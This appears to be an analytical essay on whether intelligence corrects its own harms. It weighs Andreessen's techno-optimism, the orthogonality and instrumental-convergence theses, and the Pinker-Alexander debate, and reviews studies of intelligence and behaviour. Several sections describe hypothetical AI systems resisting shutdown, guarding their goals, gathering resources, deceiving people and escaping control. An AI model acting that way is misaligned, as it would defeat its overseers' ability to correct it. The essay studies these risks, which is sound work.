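# Can intelligence be relied on to correct its own harms? Techno-optimism in AI safety debates

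## What techno-optimists claim about intelligence

Techno-optimism is the view that technology has made the good in the world outweigh the bad and will continue to do so. In debates about artificial intelligence, techno-optimists often also believe that more intelligence is good to have, and that still more will repair whatever damage it does. Those who believe this tend to conclude that we should welcome machines as intelligent as engineers can make them. Critics answer that people have used intelligence to do great harm, that AI gives them more ways to do it, and that some mistakes are irreversible.

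For most of its history, this argument was about people. AI systems now do work that required a trained expert a few years ago, so the argument also bears on how much machine intelligence to build, how fast, and with what precautions. Precautions mostly cause delay if intelligence reliably corrects its own harms, but if it does so only under certain conditions, someone has to check whether those conditions hold.

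Intelligence here means the ability to find effective ways to reach goals across many kinds of problem. The goals can be good or bad, so a poisoner and a toxicologist may be equally intelligent. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and keep to the limits that people intend. Misuse is the harm people do by using a working AI system for bad ends, and the system may be doing exactly what its user wants. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Either misuse or a failure of alignment might create such a risk.

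### Andreessen's two essays

The best-known optimist in this debate is Marc Andreessen, an American investor who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, Andreessen (2023) wrote that smarter people do better in almost every domain, including school results, income, physical health, conflict resolution, understanding other people's perspectives and parenting. He considered this the best-validated conclusion of social science. He also credited human intelligence with giving us science, medicine and energy, as well as "ethics, morality", and with raising the standard of living some 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He concluded that because AI will augment that intelligence, all of these outcomes should get much better.

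Most of the individual outcomes on the list benefit the intelligent person, and those such as income and occupational status don't measure how the neighbours fared. Only a few, such as parenting and conflict resolution, benefit other people, so the list's support for the claim that intelligence makes people morally better as well as more successful depends on those few.

The same essay promises every child an AI tutor of infinite patience and compassion, and wars with fewer deaths because commanders will have better advice. Yet Andreessen dismissed the fear that AI might decide to kill people as a category error. He argued that AI is code that people own and control, that it "doesn't want", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, called this a bait and switch because Andreessen credits the machine with virtues when making promises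 but treats it as mere code when someone raises a danger. (Jacobs also complained that the essay's list of what intelligence has achieved leaves out weapons.) The two descriptions are compatible if "compassionate" refers only to how the system behaves, but Andreessen doesn't explain what would make it behave that way.

Andreessen's essay on a16z's site considers the five AI risks he thought people raise most often. It rejects four and accepts one, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. His answer is to enforce the laws that already forbid hacking, theft and bioweapons, and to use AI for defence, an idea that Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, later developed into a programme called d/acc. Andreessen wrote that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in the hands of people with bad goals also make it powerful in the hands of people with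 good ones. This is a large concession, because it separates capabilities from goals and makes the outcome depend on who has the capabilities and what their goals are.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) put the claim in its most general form: "Intelligence makes everything better." He argued that smart people and smart societies outperform less smart ones on virtually every metric, and that we should expand intelligence as fully and broadly as we can. He thought intelligence was already in an upward spiral, as the world economy recruits more smart people, people and machines combine into companies and networks, and AI makes both people and machines more capable. He called AI "a universal problem solver" and claimed that slowing it down would cost lives.

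Andreessen's claim about technology is more relevant to the question of correction. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem, "whether created by nature or by technology". He gives seven examples: starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty. He pairs most of them with the invention that dealt with them, such as vaccines for pandemics and the Green Revolution in crop yields for starvation. All seven problems existed long before modern industry and none was caused by technology, so the examples support his claim about problems created by nature but not his claim about problems created by technology. He comes closest to supporting the latter in a passage on the environment, where he points out that US carbon emissions per head are lower than they were a century ago and argues that nuclear fission could supply almost unlimited energy without emissions.

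The word "material" also narrows the claim. Andreessen calls techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one. Whether a society uses a solution it already has is largely a political matter, and here he relies mainly on markets, which he thinks work even when the people in them are not well intentioned.

### Strong and modest optimism

In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), published the year before the manifesto, the philosopher John Danaher proposed a way to grade such views. He defined techno-optimism as the stance that good outweighs bad in the world, or will come to, and that technology is a large part of the reason. The strength of the stance depends on how far its holders expect good to outweigh bad, how sure they are, and how large a role they give technology. In the strongest form, good is certain to prevail by a wide margin, and technology is both necessary and sufficient for this.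 In the weakest, good may prevail by a small margin, with technology as an important but not decisive help.

The manifesto is near the strong end on the role of technology. Andreessen says that everything good is downstream of growth, and he calls technology "the only perpetual source of growth". His certainty about the future is harder to place. He tells his opponents that their fears are unwarranted and the future is bright, but he also disclaims utopia. He closes by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that optimism is a duty and that the future is open, which means it could also go badly.

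According to Danaher, any argument for techno-optimism, strong or weak, needs four parts: a standard of value for telling good from bad, a statement of present or predicted facts, an evaluation that the good outweighs the bad given those facts and that standard, and a premise that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. Andreessen's standard is largely material abundance, which he measures by falling prices. His facts are the long rise in living standards, which he credits to technology.

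People can dispute any of these parts, including the facts. Danaher gives the example of the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams when it appeared in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Optimists cite the change as a sign that economies can grow while using fewer natural resources. Critics reply that total resource use matters, and that it often rises while the amount in each can falls.

Danaher concludes that nobody can defend the strong forms of techno-optimism. One reason is that technological progress is too hard to foresee. It has been uneven and has depended a good deal on luck, so certainty about future inventions seems to rest on faith. Another reason is that invention is not enough, because some inventions, such as the nuclear bomb, are dangerous. Societies need some way of choosing which ideas to develop, and the institutions that choose all select for something other than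 the general good: markets for profit, democracies for what the majority prefers, science for what other researchers can replicate, and regulators for what fits the rules. Danaher grants that what these institutions select may correlate roughly with what is good for people, and his optimism depends on improving that correlation.

He does defend a modest optimism based on human agency. He thinks it is possible, perhaps probable, that technology will help the good to prevail, provided people choose the right goals and build the right institutions, and that people who believe they can do this are more likely to try. He supports this last claim with psychological research, including studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could affect their own outcomes tended to do better. Extending such findings from patients to a civilisation is a large step, and his conclusion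 is correspondingly careful. He encourages people to work towards a good future without claiming that they will succeed.

Another philosopher, replying to Danaher in the same journal that year, thought he had picked the wrong test. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, even if she has no opinion on whether the world contains more good than bad. Most of us want to know whether to welcome a technology, which depends on how likely each possible outcome is and how good or bad it would be. An optimist, on this account, is someone who thinks that, given these possible outcomes, we should prefer the technology's arrival to going without it.

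The same person can be an optimist on one account and a pessimist on the other. Suppose someone believed that a technology had an 80% chance of doing good overall and a 20% chance of ending humankind. She could count as an optimist under Danaher's template, because she thinks the good will *probably* prevail. On the rival account she is a pessimist, since nobody should prefer that gamble to going without the technology. The rival account seems more useful for AI because it keeps a likely benefit from obscuring an unlikely catastrophe.

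### Better values and better repairs

Andreessen's essays conflate two claims that need separate evidence. The benevolence claim is that more intelligent agents tend to have better values or behave better. He comes close to this claim when he credits intelligence for ethics and morality, or lists conflict resolution among the things smarter people are good at. The self-correction claim is that more intelligence will find and apply the remedy for whatever harm intelligence causes. His argument for defensive AI is an example, as is his belief that technology will solve the problems it created.

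The self-correction claim and the benevolence claim can each be true without the other. Suppose a chemical works leaks poison into a town's groundwater. The managers are very clever but care no more about the town than dull managers would, so they hide the leak. Equally clever outsiders trace the poison, design a filter and persuade a court to make the company install it. Intelligence has repaired the harm without improving anybody's character, so only the self-correction claim is true. Now suppose instead that the managers' consciences have grown along with their abilities, and they would give up the whole company to undo the harm. If no known process gets this poison out of an aquifer, and the town is gone by the time anyone invents one, only the benevolence claim is true.

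The leak also gives a fair idea of what any correction requires:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone finds a remedy.
3. The people with the power to apply the remedy want to apply it.
4. The remedy comes before the damage is irreversible.

These four conditions, detection, remedy, willingness and timing, must all hold. For example, a town with a design for a filter will keep drinking poisoned water if nobody is willing to pay for it.

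Intelligence most clearly helps with detection and remedy, because both require finding things out. Willingness depends on what people or machines are trying to achieve, and being able to reach goals does not by itself make those goals good. If the benevolence claim were true, more intelligence would help with willingness too. Timing depends on how fast the harm spreads and how soon the remedy arrives, and more intelligence can speed up either. Andreessen's sentence about material problems is a claim only about remedy, so someone could accept it fully and still expect some harms to go uncorrected.

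### The camps in 2026

By September 2026, news organisations were publishing guides to the debate over AI. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) describes warring camps and "a cautious middle", while McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices. Four positions matter most to the question of whether intelligence can be relied on to correct its own harms.

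Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes accelerationists as wanting to expand AI's capabilities as quickly as possible, without government meddling or safety concerns that they consider overhyped. Fortune (2023) counted Andreessen's manifesto as a statement of this view. Accelerationists expect AI's harms to be corrected without deliberate effort, while cautious optimists expect correction only if people work for it. Vox reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes the technology he is building could wipe out humanity unless laboratories and governments guide it carefully. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls that warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

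Some people doubt the extinction story, as Huang does, but still worry a great deal about what people will do with AI. They mostly doubt that the willingness condition holds, since the people who profit from a harm are often the ones who could stop it. These sceptics overlap with the critical scholars who stress the harms AI is already doing. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes those scholars from both accelerationists and people who warn of extinction.

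Advocates of a halt doubt that correction would come in time. Kaste (2025) reported that Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity, and after an extinction nobody would be left to apply a remedy. The AI safety community itself includes both this camp and the cautious optimists. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divides the community into people who would race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) safely and people who would not race at all.

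Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, started out as a complete optimist. *A guide to the AI tribes*, by micheljusten, quotes a passage from around 1998 in which he listed human pain and the likely ruin of the planet and wrote that "the Singularity will solve these problems", meaning the point at which machine intelligence surpasses our own. He wanted to reach it as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, which implies that he no longer expected intelligence to bring benevolence by itself. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants AI development to stop.

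## Whether greater intelligence brings better values

If the benevolence claim were true, the managers of the leaking chemical works would want to clean up the aquifer once they became intelligent enough, and nobody would need to take them to court. Few people in the AI debate state the claim that bluntly, but there is a serious philosophical argument for it, and Yudkowsky once believed it.

### From moral truth to moral conduct

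The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they hold whatever anyone happens to think or want.
2. Reason can discover them.
3. Discovering a moral truth gives an agent a motive to act on it.

The argument that greater intelligence brings better values depends on three premises, all of which philosophers dispute: more intelligent agents reason better about morality, a sufficiently intelligent agent will know what is right, and an agent that knows what is right will want to do it.

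Moral realists believe that moral truths exist. Anti-realists think that moral judgements express or depend on somebody's attitudes, in which case a superintelligence could discover only what various people approve of. In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) puts the odds of realism at about 85%. He then argues that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died and we may as well plan as though realism were true. He gives this wager even odds of succeeding, halves the remaining 15%, and concludes that there is a 92.5% chance that realism is true. This is a mistake, because a wager can give us a reason to act as though realism were true but can't make realism more probable, and a machine's behaviour doesn't depend on what we have reason to assume.

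If moral truths exist, Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason why an AI couldn't work them out by thinking, as it would the truths of mathematics and logic. An AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus, he argues, and would know that there can't be married bachelors. A commenter on the post answered that false views about logic may collapse into contradiction, but false moral views don't seem incoherent. The commenter pictured the possible beliefs as a spider's web with many dense clusters of coherent views. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands towards a cluster, but nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others. Bentham's Bulldog replied that reasoning lets us grasp new truths as well as tidy up the beliefs we start with. History doesn't easily settle this, since the abolition of slavery could be a discovery made by reason or the working out of sympathies that people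 already had.

Both sides appeal to a case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a convention of the calendar. Parfit thought this preference was irrational even though it rests on no false belief. Bentham's Bulldog infers that a fully rational AI would drop such preferences, and that it would likewise see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

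But the man in the story makes no mistake that more intelligence would correct. "Rational" can mean weighing evidence well and avoiding inconsistency, or it can mean responding to the reasons there really are. The man may be perfectly rational in the first sense while failing badly in the second. Intelligence, as the ability to find effective ways to reach goals, is much closer to the first. Anyone who assumes that a very intelligent machine must also respond to the right reasons has assumed the benevolence claim instead of arguing for it.

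In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered what two traditional views of motivation imply for machines. David Hume thought that reason alone can't tell us what to want, and he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. On a Humean view, a machine of any intelligence could value almost anything. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a rational being has reason to be moral simply because it is rational. Chalmers reasoned that if Kant is right, and if intelligence and rationality go together closely enough, an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. Both conditions are large, and engineers have no way to test whether Kant is right.

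A moral motive must also be strong enough to outweigh an agent's other motives. Plenty of people don't do what they know they ought to do. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that a fully rational AI would be free of this weakness of will, and that clever psychopaths therefore don't refute him. He also accepts that a machine that found the true morality might conclude that it should replace us with something better, and he says that in that case we ought to let it. So even if the philosophical argument succeeded completely, it would not support Andreessen's promise that life will get better for *people*.

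### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky's early optimism rested on a similar argument, which he described in a series of autobiographical posts in 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls that in 1997 he believed any superintelligence would understand what was right better than people could and would automatically do it. He admitted that he didn't know what morality ultimately was, but this didn't worry him because he expected the superintelligence to find out.

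Some people doubted that there was anything to find. He argued that if life has no meaning, nothing we do makes any difference, so we can ignore that possibility and plan for the case in which life does have a meaning. In that case, a superintelligence will discover the meaning and act on it. Bentham's Bulldog made nearly the same wager a quarter of a century later. The older Yudkowsky thought the flaw was his unexamined assumption that "right" meant "what an argument could persuade any mind to do". Some things might be right, and worth caring about, even though no argument for them would persuade every mind.

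*Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how he changed his mind gradually while working on a benevolent AI. He kept repairing his plan and finding new reasons for it without ever saying outright that he had been wrong. By his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he finally gave up his old view when he began to think of an intelligence as a process that steers the future towards some target. He could then see no reason why the target had to be a good one.

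Another of his posts from that year, *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, gives the reasoning in general form. A mind is a physical system that takes in an argument and does something as a result. For any system that hears the argument and agrees, we can describe another that hears the same words and does the opposite. This is a good reason to doubt that moral arguments would move every possible mind, but it doesn't show how many of the minds engineers are likely to build would be unmoved.

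### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their standard form in his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple agent to represent, or an agent whose one aim is to become stupid.

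Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate an agent. Even if some beliefs could, he argued, the agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. A machine also might not have beliefs and desires that work as ours do. Bostrom could accept that a fully rational agent must be moral, because his thesis is about intelligence. A machine that isn't fully rational in this sense might still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, although people often treat the two as incompatible.

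Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents would probably pursue some of the same things, because those things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology, and resources. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to catalogue the world's beetles can't do so if somebody switches it off. It will work faster with more computers, and it will need money or energy to run them. It can come into conflict with people over all of these without any ill will toward them.

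The tendency to preserve one's present goals matters most for the claim that greater intelligence brings benevolence. The cataloguing machine would judge any proposed change to its goals by how many beetles would get catalogued as a result. If it foresaw that a course of moral philosophy would make it less inclined to catalogue beetles, it would have a reason to skip the course, or to study only enough to predict what people would do. More intelligence would make it better at foreseeing such effects on its goals.

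People don't behave quite like that. We take up new aims, grow out of old ones and sometimes try to become better than we are, perhaps because we have many goals and none of them fully determines what we do. Bostrom's second thesis describes a tendency, which is strongest in an agent that pursues a stable goal over a long period and has real opportunities to gain power. How closely a given machine fits that description is a separate question.

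### Possible and likely

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible. If it is true, intelligence doesn't *guarantee* good values. But the benevolence claim is that more intelligent agents *tend* to have better values, which can be true however many exceptions are possible, just as tall people tend to be better at basketball even though a tall person can be bad at it.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who warn about AI for defending the modest thesis that a hostile superintelligence is possible, which is hard to deny, and then writing as though they had shown it to be probable. The post grants that Bostrom's arguments work against the idea that AI is obviously guaranteed to behave morally. An artificial mind need not care about loyalty, fairness or reputation as members of a social species do, and whether it will depends on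 how people make it.

Some people who warn about AI openly make the stronger claim. In *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that superintelligent AI is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like the field's current understanding and methods. The forecast depends heavily on that last condition, and it needs premises about training methods and about how poorly developers can check the results. Bostrom's thesis supplies neither, though it does explain why developers can't skip the checking on the grounds that the machine is clever.

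The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the stronger claim, the "practical version" of orthogonality. Anyone who really accepts it, he wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), "can't regard education, knowledge, and enlightenment as instruments for moral betterment". In the usual paperclip story, a machine with the goal of making paperclips destroys humanity to get the raw material. Aaronson was struck that this machine would have mastered human moral philosophy more completely than any person, in order to deceive us, yet would never use that learning to question its goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial," he wrote. He added that the academics who became Nazis were mostly second-raters, a historical claim that needs its own evidence.

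Some readers thought Aaronson had misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, since it rules out only a *necessary* connection between intelligence and goals. This seems a little unfair, because he had specified the practical version. A better reply is that moral education relies on feelings people already have. A child who minds when others suffer may become kinder after learning that fish feel pain, or that a distant famine is as real as a near one, while a person with no such feelings might learn the same facts and not change. So education could improve most people morally even if orthogonality is true of minds in general. One reader of the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post doubted even that education improves people morally, and thought it worth testing whether college makes students more ethical.

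Aaronson's objection can still make disaster seem less likely. Bentham's Bulldog, who quotes it with approval, thinks the orthogonality thesis is about 50% likely to be true and puts the chance that AI ends humanity at about 8%. He thinks that someone who is 99% sure we will all die, but who finds his philosophical views plausible, should lower that estimate to around 50%. He doesn't suggest that anyone should stop worrying, and on his own figures it would be reckless to rely on the benevolence claim, because the consequences of being wrong are so severe.

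### Two senses of intelligence

Another objection accepts Bostrom's thesis but questions how people can use it. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises: that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go along with any goal.

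Müller and Cannon think the premises are plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence of the human kind to outdo people at everything and escape their control, and this includes the ability to reflect on whether its goals are worth having. Orthogonality is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to find means to a given goal. The argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises, and if it doesn't, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false. They accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but they don't attribute that danger to superintelligence.

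The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year and defended the standard argument. A machine may well be able to think about its goals, but doing so won't necessarily change them. To judge whether cataloguing beetles is worthwhile, the beetle machine needs a standard, and the one it has is its goal of cataloguing beetles. It might argue well that its existence is pointless and still continue cataloguing. Müller and Cannon need reflection to push goals in a particular direction, so their argument again depends on the premise that finding moral truths is motivating.

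A machine might not need full general intelligence to be dangerous. Instrumental skills such as planning, persuasion, programming and engineering might be enough to put it beyond human control. Müller and Cannon could answer that a machine unable to question its goals would be brittle, and that people would outwit it somewhere. That may be true, but it is a prediction about which abilities occur together in practice, whereas Müller and Cannon set out to find a flaw in the logic.

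The definition of intelligence used here avoids the ambiguity because it covers many kinds of problem without specifying the goals. Under this definition, the orthogonality thesis is plausible, and a machine's intelligence could be general enough to make it dangerous.

### Pinker and Alexander

Many of these disagreements came up again in the autumn of 2026, when the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Pinker does not defend the benevolence claim, although he is optimistic about progress in general.

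His view goes back at least to *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter in the 2019 essay collection *Possible Minds*. There Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use novel means to attain a goal, and insisted that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is very close to orthogonality, though he draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competitive process, and that engineers don't have to build those goals into AI. In his view, people who expect a superintelligence to enslave us have mistaken a circuit in the brain of one species of primate for the nature of intelligence.

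This is a convincing answer to stories about robots that lust for power, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which requires no such lust. The beetle machine would seek more computers because they help it achieve its goal, just as a baker buys more ovens to bake more bread. Pinker did discuss machines that cause harm by pursuing a goal too literally, such as one that floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called these scenarios self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders about what we meant. He argued that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence and can't be left out by accident.

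The point about blunders applies to a machine that misunderstands its instructions, but not to one that understands them and has other aims. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet many of us know this and use contraception anyway. A machine could likewise know what its makers wanted and have no motivation to provide it. The point about testing is stronger, but it assumes that people will test thoroughly, that the tests will reveal the machine's aims, and that nobody in a hurry will deploy it regardless. Pinker's optimism therefore depends on people and institutions, as he acknowledged in the chapter when he accused prophets of technological doom of underestimating the power of norms, laws and ideas.

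The exchange began on 20 September, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Six days later Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined, arguing that debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He accepted that the dangers of AI are real but stood by his view that most extinction scenarios, including the paperclip maximiser, are preposterous.

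Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes and answers Pinker's argument about intelligence. Pinker argues that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power and extrapolate it from animals, through dull and smart humans, to an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets" in the 2019 chapter.

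Alexander replied that his argument doesn't require omniscience. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will eventually surpass humans. He also reviewed Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022 both men took part in a long email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as companies made them larger. Aaronson, who was also involved, recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was among those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 failed, for example, to say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Pinker guessed that larger models would keep making such mistakes, and in 2023 he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander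 points out that GPT-4 could add the trophies and that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

He also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and other animals. Among AI models, the ones that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. A sceptic could say that models improve at everything because companies give each new one more data and computing power, and that this doesn't show a single underlying ability. That may be right, but it is little comfort if the abilities keep rising together. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023)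 replied similarly to the view that intelligence is a collection of task-specific tricks, arguing that a machine that had mastered all of them would still be dangerous.

Alexander has the stronger argument on capability. Pinker's 2019 claim that AI was restricted to problems needing no stepwise or abstract reasoning is now out of date. Pinker's point about experiments has held up better, because a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow. This may slow down an AI's harms, but it would also slow down the remedies.

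Neither Alexander nor Pinker expects a superintelligence to be good because it is intelligent, and the two are closer on this question than their tone suggests. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice, observes that both think AI is dangerous and want it regulated. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Pinker is reassured that the machine would depend on people for chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. By November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, was criticizing Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which range from one in five to one in three.

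### AI trained on human writing

Bostrom's 2012 orthogonality thesis is about possible minds in general, but the AI systems that companies sell today come from a small part of that range. Developers train a language model to predict enormous quantities of human writing, including millions of arguments, apologies and sermons, and then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. Such a model starts out much closer to us than a mind picked at random, whose goals could be almost anything, and the thesis gives no reason to expect the model's goals to be alien.

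Training a model on human writing gives no reason to expect its values to be good. That writing includes fraud, propaganda and cruelty, and a model has to learn these too in order to predict the text. Bentham's Bulldog is somewhat encouraged that GPT-4 could discuss morality as coherently as anything else. This shows that a model can acquire moral knowledge, which both sides of the debate can accept, since the paperclip maximiser in Aaronson's example was also an expert in moral philosophy. Researchers have to test models to find out whether this knowledge guides what a model does when it works unsupervised.

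Critics of the simple theoretical picture also point out that current models don't seem to pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. They have learned to imitate many kinds of people, and they respond to context, so instrumental convergence may apply to them only weakly. But customers want agents that carry out long projects without giving up, and developers train models to do this. The more persistently a model pursues a fixed goal, the more Bostrom's reasoning applies to it.

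If a model trained in this way does behave decently, it does so because of what it learned from and what its developers rewarded. Better values might then accompany greater intelligence for several generations of models, because the same companies are working on both. An observer could easily mistake this for evidence that intelligence itself brings benevolence. The difference would become clear if someone with other purposes obtained a model. A thief who wanted help with fraud, for example, could keep its skills and try to train away its scruples.

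## What the human record shows about intelligence and harm

Very capable machines are so new that no one has been able to measure whether ability and decency tend to go together in them. Researchers can measure this in people, who differ considerably in intelligence and leave records of their behavior.

### Crime, giving and cooperation

Some of the largest studies come from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an intelligence test when they enlisted for military service. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the scores of 700,514 men with court records up to 2009. Among the full brothers in the study, men convicted of violent crimes scored on average 0.72 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points, below the rest.

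Full brothers usually share a home as well as parents, so comparing them removes much of the influence of family. When the researchers did this, the association fell by nearly half, partly because of imprecision in the test. About 66 in every 1,000 of these men had a conviction for violence. By a rough calculation from the study's coefficients, a man who scored one standard deviation above average on the test would have a risk of about 30 in 1,000 based on the comparison with men in general, and about 44 in 1,000 based on the comparison between brothers.

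Convictions count only offenders who are caught, and Frisell and colleagues thought that less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and fare worse under interrogation. Studies elsewhere disagree about how offending varies with intelligence. Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort*, found that offending among Finnish men born in 1987 fell fairly steadily as intelligence rose. Mears and Cochran (2013), in *What Is the Effect of IQ On Offending?*, found less offending at both ends of the IQ scale than in the middle in American data, and warned that statistical methods may be unable to separate IQ from social class.

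Intelligence is not much use in violent crime, but embezzlement and accounting fraud need some skill and usually a position of trust. *Cognitive Biases and Moral-Regulatory Mechanisms in White-Collar Crime* (2026), a review of research on such offences, concludes that they often arise from distorted judgement and from the ways offenders justify their conduct to themselves.

Another Swedish study, Elinder and Erixson's *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (2023), examined good behaviour. It linked the enlistment scores of 1.2 million people, nearly all of them men, to tax, voting and vehicle records. People who scored one standard deviation higher in intelligence were 41% more likely to give to charity, 30% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to have an eco-friendly car. When the researchers compared twins, the figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%,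 and PsyPost reports that the difference in cars was no longer statistically significant. The acts were modest, since a single gift of about $20 in four years counted as giving and a vote for any party counted. Among earlier studies that used laboratory games in which people decide how much money to share, some found intelligent players more generous, some less generous and some no different.

The best experiment on cooperation helps explain why the results vary. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, ran a series of games with 792 University of Warwick students. In the main one, they sorted students by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Two players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned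 50 and the cooperator 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner.

The groups with high and low scores cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the high-scoring groups came to cooperate between 80% and 90% of the time, while the low-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points now but can lose 23 points in every later round if the partner stops cooperating too. The less intelligent students defected more often, even right after a round in which both players had cooperated.

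The more intelligent students don't seem to have been any nicer. In a questionnaire afterwards, they were as likely as the less intelligent students to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt good. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation stayed low in nearly all the groups, including the more intelligent ones. Intelligence had helped the students understand their own long-run interests better, which made them good partners when they expected to meet again and could punish each other. This is valuable, and much of civilised life may depend on it, but it is weak evidence for the benevolence claim.

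### A wider circle of moral concern

The philosopher Peter Singer makes a stronger claim for reason, that it has widened moral concern. In 1981 he argued that people have gradually widened the circle of those whose interests they consider, from the tribe to the nation, then to all human beings, and finally to animals. In *Evolved humans more rational and less violent than ever before*, Singer (2012) explains that reason evolved for selfish purposes, because it helped our ancestors solve problems and avoid danger. But it also lets us see that outsiders are like us in the ways that matter, and then leaving them out begins to look arbitrary. Singer compares reason to an escalator because it may carry people further than they meant to go.

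Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) is a history of the decline of violence. A European's chance of being murdered is now less than a tenth of what it was 500 years ago. Pinker connected part of the decline to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores since testing began. Scores have risen most on questions that require abstract reasoning, the skill a person needs to see a quarrel from someone else's position.

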